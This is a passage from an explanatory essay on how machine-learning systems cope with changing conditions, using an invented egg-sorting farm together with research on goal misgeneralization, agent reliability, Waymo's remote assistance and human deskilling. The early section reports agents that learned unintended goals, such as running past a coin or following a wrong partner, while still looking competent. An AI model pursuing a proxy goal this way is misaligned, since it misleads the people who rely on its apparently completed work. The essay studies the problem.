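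The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But in training, going right had earned the same points as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Treating any patch of shell that isn't brown as dirt is the same kind of shortcut.

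Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with a plain loss of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They also defined the difference mathematically. Take the path an agent followed and calculate how probable it would be in two cases. In the first, something was heading for a goal. In the second, a device was following arbitrary fixed rules. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal. They tested the definition on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a particular square. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a more probable path:

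| What happened when the grid changed | Heading for a goal | Arbitrary device | Resulting chance that it was heading for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the square in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |
| Went to where the square used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Got stuck | 72 | 69 | 7% |

The calculation doesn't separate the first two rows, because both paths look purposeful, and only the reward distinguishes them. The calculation is also practical only for very small problems, because it sums over every goal the agent might have.

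It can be hard to guess which wrong goal a system has learned. In one experiment, researchers made the wall at the end of a game level passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward had given its highest values to positions beside the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong rules from the same training. In another game, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, showing an unintended preference for colour over shape.

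Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing in other kinds of system. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, it asked what 6 was. In another experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained with a partner that always knew the order. When the team swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, although its score was among its inputs. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which usually wouldn't have lost it any points. Their definition of goal misgeneralization depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't require the program to contain a goal or want anything.

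A hypothetical egg-collecting robot could fail in both ways. Suppose it earns a point in training for every egg it puts in its basket, and every egg in the training barn lies in a nest box. The farm then moves it to a barn where a tenth of the hens lay on the floor. If the robot loses its skill, it jams against an unfamiliar perch, and someone finds it within the hour. If it has learned to empty nest boxes rather than to collect eggs, it steers around the hens, passes the eggs on the floor, and returns on time with about a tenth fewer eggs. The log shows a completed round, so the staff might blame the hens for the shortfall.

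More varied training helped when it varied the right feature. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent went to the coin far more often, and more random levels helped further. But CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the agent had already trained on many different layouts, and that variety alone had not prevented the failure. The designers had to know to vary the coin's position. In a similar maze game, where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position varied over quite a large area during training.

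Training can also end before the relevant variety appears. One of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step games did not keep collecting them. The egg farm's April trial has the same weakness because it ends before the summer heat.

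### Agents in an unfamiliar game

These agents were small networks that learned one game each. Current language models train on far more material, so a better question is whether they can handle something their training didn't cover. Epoch AI, a research group, tests this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model gets the rulebook, plays the same opening section ten times and keeps notes. Only the last two games count, and the score is the number of objectives reached out of 21.

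The first results, reported in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), were poor. The models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated games, far below the 20 that an experienced human had reached. They kept choosing similar decks of cards and needlessly lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

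That conclusion is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026), the strongest models have scored above the median human on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and occasionally match the best of the 13 people who played under similar conditions. The models now learn from practice too. In July, models scored about the same or worse after eight practice games than with no practice. By October, several leading models scored two to three objectives higher after practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored five higher in one setting.

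Part of Astra's first jump came from a single card that let players skip much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also used it, so it was a legitimate strategy, but Epoch AI wanted to measure learning more broadly and banned the card. Astra's published score comes from games without it.

The game is an easier test than a farm because the rules stay the same from one attempt to the next, the model has time to practise, and the opening section is always the same. The results also depended on settings outside the model. When a long game fills a model's working memory, the software condenses the earlier text into a summary. Summarising sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Anyone who changes the software around an agent should therefore retest the agent, even if the model and the task are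 the same.

### Capability and reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, argues that greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater reliability, so developers have to test reliability separately. It draws on safety-critical engineering to split reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it gets gradually worse or fails abruptly when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety is how serious the consequences are when it fails.

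Two egg-collecting robots with the same average success rate could differ in consistency and robustness. Suppose each completes 90% of its morning rounds. Robot A fails at random, and Robot B fails whenever the floor is wet, which happens one morning in ten. One measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. With eight attempts at each morning's round, Robot A succeeds every time on 0.9⁸, or 43%, of mornings, while Robot B does so on 90%. Robot B is more consistent, and the farm could probably manage it more easily by not using it when the floor is wet. But it is less robust, because its success rate would fall sharply in a wetter barn, while Robot A's might not.

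### Repairing faster and noticing sooner

The strongest argument for broad training is that it makes failures easier to repair, since no collection will contain everything. If a broad model already has features for most plants or shells, a new kind needs a few labelled examples instead of a day's retraining. The board-game results suggest that general models are also getting better at adapting by themselves, having gone from no learning to several objectives in only a few months. On this view, unusual cases will keep appearing, but each will take very little work to handle.

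The sceptical reply is that somebody has to notice the new kind before anyone can label it, and broad competence makes that slower. The robot that skips floor eggs finishes its rounds, and a weed that passes for an onion leaves no mark in the machine's records. How much a quick repair is worth therefore depends on how long the problem goes unseen. Take a new kind of egg that the sorter always gets wrong, on a belt that runs ten hours a day with 600 hand checks. If the kind makes up 2% of the eggs, a day's checks will probably reveal it. If it makes up 0.1%, the checks include one about every two days, so staff who need to see three before they suspect a pattern will take about five days. The table assumes that the belt keeps running throughout:

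| Share of the belt | Wrong before anyone notices | Wrong during a day's retraining | Wrong during a three-minute repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 750 | 150 | about 1 |

The quick repair halves the damage from the more common kind of new egg but reduces the damage from the rarer kind by only about a sixth. For the rarer kind, noticing the new eggs in half the time would prevent more than twice as much damage as the repair does.

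## What changing conditions mean for automating a whole job

The farm's sorter grades 98% of familiar eggs correctly, but this doesn't mean it does 98% of the grading, because a person would have to check every egg to find the mistakes. The farm can either accept those mistakes or have the sorter set aside the eggs it is least certain about for a person to grade. In the second case, how much of the job is automated depends on how many eggs the sorter sets aside and how long a person spends on each.

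### Eighty-three minutes or fifty-six hours

In this invented example, the farm sorts 100,000 eggs a day. In an ordinary week the sorter sets aside 0.5% of them, many by mistake. A person needs 10 seconds to check each one, because these eggs are hard to judge. That is 500 eggs and 83 minutes of work a day. Then the farm replaces its hens with a paler strain. For a week, until the staff have retrained and tested the sorter, it sets aside 20% of the eggs. That is 20,000 eggs and about 56 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts.

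Sorting every egg by hand, at three seconds for an average egg, would take 83 hours a day. The machine therefore saves about 98% of the labour in an ordinary week but only a third in the week the new hens arrive. If it set aside more than 30% of the eggs, the farm would save time by switching it off.

If a new strain arrives every 60 weeks, the work averages 2.3 hours a day, so a manager might keep one part-time grader. But in the week the strain arrives, a belt at full speed sends 3,000 eggs an hour to the tray, and one person can grade only 360 of them an hour.

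Some human work doesn't shrink. At the same pace, the 600 daily checks take 100 minutes, longer than it takes to grade the eggs set aside on an ordinary day. Somebody also has to clean the lens, photograph the new flock and agree with the buyer on what a new grading rule means.

The farm can at least book temporary graders, because it orders the hens months ahead. Waymo had no such notice in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the rush of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

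Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo then gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they need fewer confirmations. That lowers the peak human workload, but it also removes some human checks when street conditions are most unusual.

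### Kinds of egg that nobody has met

The farm will also receive kinds of egg that its staff have never seen. If the staff inspect 10,000 eggs and find 12 kinds that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next egg is of an unseen kind is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%.

If we shuffle the 10,000 eggs and remove the last one, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 eggs that are the only example of their kind. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000. The next egg off the belt is in almost the same position as the removed egg, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 0.12%. At 100,000 eggs a day, that is about 120 eggs, though an estimate based on a count of only 12 could easily be off by half.

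The argument fails when the flock changes, because an egg from next month's flock couldn't have been in that shuffle. If duck eggs start to make up 2% of the eggs on the belt, the share of eggs that are of unseen kinds is about 17 times the estimate.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that appear in the data too rarely for a model to learn them well:

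blind-spot mass = sum of P(x) over every kind x with fewer than τ examples

With τ = 1, this is the share that Good-Turing estimates. With τ = 5, the estimated share is about 95% both in a dataset of 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and in one of 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis.

The 95% figure depends heavily on how finely the team divided the data. In the hospital records, it means that only about 14 admissions had a diagnosis shared by at least five patients, which is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses. The sensor recordings cover only 12 activities, and the five that the paper lists, such as walking and climbing stairs, have over 100 examples each. The figure reaches 95% only after the team also splits the recordings into fine steps of tilt and intensity. The same could happen with the farm's data. If 10,000 photographs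 are spread over 48 combinations of hen age, season, strain and washing, each combination has about 200. Adding ten kinds of dirt and twenty shapes of crack makes 9,600 combinations, with about one photograph each.

A network may make few mistakes on a kind of egg it has rarely seen, since it can use what it learned from similar eggs. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts, one for well-covered kinds and one for the rest, and weight each by its share. If a sorter is 98% accurate overall and 95% of its eggs belong to poorly covered kinds, it must get at least 97.9% of those eggs right. The measure of poor coverage is more useful as a warning about the test than as a prediction of mistakes, because nobody can estimate an error rate for a kind of egg from one or two photographs. It also assumes, like Good-Turing, that every example comes from one unchanging distribution.

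### Rare cases that add up

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares collecting driving data to estimating a lottery's payoffs from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, the one people care about. Severe crashes are so rare per mile that a sample of driving can miss them just as easily.

Engineers call unusual situations like these edge cases. Koopman argues that they have a heavy tail, meaning that each kind is very rare but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Suppose 0.1% of the farm's eggs, or 100 a day, are odd. If they belong to three kinds, the staff will have plenty of examples of each within a week. If they belong to 10,000 equally common kinds, each kind turns up about once in 100 days, and teaching the sorter to handle 100 kinds reduces the number of odd eggs it can't handle by about one a day.

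Some edge cases are combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian has a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but too few of these scenes for a model to learn the difference.

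Koopman therefore doubts that collecting more data will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and adds that retraining on a known edge case sometimes doesn't fix it. In the meantime, remote human helpers are a critical part of the safety system. For this to work, the car has to request help when it needs it, which is difficult because neural networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The helper then needs a clear view of the situation, enough time, and the means to resolve it, and can still make a mistake.

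Koopman counts any mistake by a car with working equipment as an edge case, so no accident could disprove the claim that edge cases cause the failures. A better test is whether the overall crash rate is falling. The L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that, by the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because there were more cars. A fleet ten times as large also meets each rare situation about ten times as often, so the public may see more strange failures from a system that is getting safer.

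### Testing on eggs unlike the training photographs

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that aviation safety standards limit failures to roughly one in a thousand hours for low-risk systems and one in a billion hours for the most critical. Software that examined ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet even the loosest of these limits, and the best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong at least once in a hundred images. A misgraded egg hurts nobody, so the farm can tolerate far more failures than an airline.

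Lohn's second argument does apply to the farm. A held-out test measures failures on familiar inputs, but a safety limit has to hold wherever the system works. Testers therefore need to estimate how often inputs of each degree of unfamiliarity will occur, and how often the system fails on each. For the farm, that might look like this (all figures invented):

| Compared with the training photographs | Share of the year's eggs | Error rate | Wrong eggs per 100,000 |
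|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 90% | 2% | 1,800 |
| Near, such as a paler brown strain | 9% | 6% | 540 |
| Far, such as blue eggs | 0.9% | 30% | 270 |
| Very far, such as soft-shelled eggs | 0.1% | 100% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 2.7% | 2,710 |

A third of the mistakes come from the tenth of the eggs that the held-out test leaves out.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs can replace some of this testing, but only if the system has a safe way to stop. The farm has one, because it can stop the belt. Lohn's example of a system without one is a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger, which has to swerve or keep going however strange the scene is.

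Lohn also tested five image networks on 1,000 photographs with ten kinds of damage, such as blur and darkening, at ten strengths. In most cases, accuracy declined gradually as the damage increased. Those networks are old now, and artificial damage is a limited substitute for the changes a new flock brings, but the result supports measuring error at several distances from the training conditions instead of setting a single cutoff between safe and unsafe.

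### People who no longer grade eggs

When the sorter sets aside a fifth of the eggs, the farm needs people who can still grade them well. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about operators in process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why human skill becomes harder to maintain as machines improve. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, along with the duty to take over when something goes wrong.

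Skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner, yet they have to take over when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned from manual work, which later operators would never acquire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who learn a job with AI agents from the start. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. On the farm, the 600 daily checks already give one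 or two people regular practice, but the arrival week needs seven people.

There is little direct evidence that AI causes this kind of loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it in doctors. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, that study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they began using software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before they began using the software, and in 22.4% of examinations done without it in the three months after. Zhou cautions that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

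A Norwegian trial came to a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
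|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results may also disagree because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary. Egg graders would be like the Polish doctors, because they take over awkward eggs while the sorter is still running.

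*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites older research in which pilots' rarely practised skills declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. Deciding whether a faint line on an egg is a crack is also a mental skill, though a much simpler one. Some regulators require practice. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, and that reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active.

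Gan and Gan also put Bainbridge's argument into a mathematical model, in which an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. In one worked example, staff catch 99.3% of errors with a good automatic checker and 86.8% with a weaker one, but the organisation with the good checker stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, while staff used to the weaker checker catch 75.0%. These figures are calculated from assumptions about how fast skill fades. The gap narrows to six points within ten periods because retraining starts at once.

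In the same example, staff catch 21.5% of errors on the first day if they accept false alarms on 5% of good items, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%. Out-of-practice egg graders could also catch more bad eggs by rejecting every doubtful egg for a few days, if the farm can accept losing the sound ones among them.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats practice as an investment, since keeping a worker involved lowers output now, even when nothing goes wrong, but builds the skill needed when the AI fails. The farm's investment would be small, because it could have seven people each grade a few hundred eggs a week. It can also store eggs overnight, which gives it time to respond that a pilot doesn't have.

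### Comparing the machine with people

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 forum post, argues that people are much harder to match than accuracy scores suggest. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. The best models for reading handwritten digits misread about one in a thousand.

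Commenters on the post objected that the two figures measure different things. A driver can usually correct a bad decision and slows down when something is puzzling, but a digit classifier gets one attempt. They also pointed out that engineers have long designed roads and cars around human mistakes. The post cited the slow arrival of self-driving cars as evidence, which is now out of date. Waymo carries passengers in more than ten US cities and, by its own count, has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

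People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. Lohn compares an early speech-recognition system with human transcribers. The software got fewer words wrong than the transcribers on one set of clearly read speech (3.1% against 5.0%), about as many on Indian-accented English (22.9% against 22.2%), and far more in real background noise (21.6% against 11.8%). A fair comparison on the farm would give the sorter and the staff the same tray of unfamiliar eggs. The staff might miss more hairline cracks than the sorter, but they would presumably notice that a duck egg isn't a hen's egg.

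### Controlling the eggs or improving the sorter

People may drive reliably partly because roads suit them, and a farm can likewise arrange its surroundings to suit the sorter. For kinds of cases that the data covers poorly, Pal and colleagues suggest either collecting more data or reducing the number of different conditions.

A hood and a fixed lamp over the belt are a cheap way to keep the lighting steady. Keeping only one strain of brown hens removes a much larger source of change, but the farm loses customers who want white or blue eggs. The farm can't stop hens from aging or summers from being hot, and a packer that handles dozens of egg types can't limit itself to one.

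Waymo can't control the roads, but it can restrict where its cars drive, as it did after the San Antonio flood and the freeway incidents. Restrictions like these make the system more reliable by having it do less of the job. Someone else has to drive the freeway trips, just as someone on the farm has to grade the blue eggs or turn the order away.

The timing of a change is also something the farm can control. Suppose it keeps four flocks instead of one and replaces them in different weeks, so that only a quarter of the eggs are new at any time. Or suppose it buys a more broadly trained sorter that sets aside 4% of a new flock's eggs during the first week instead of 20%. With the other figures unchanged, the human work would be:

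| Arrangement | Hours a day in an arrival week | Average hours a day over 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One flock, present sorter | 55.6 | 2.3 |
| Four staggered flocks, present sorter | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| One flock, broader sorter | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Four staggered flocks, broader sorter | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Staggering the flocks cuts the peak from seven people to two and needs no new technology, but it doesn't reduce the total work. The broader sorter reduces both the peak and the total work, assuming it is right about the extra eggs it no longer sets aside. The farm would have to grade a random sample of those eggs from each new flock to find out.
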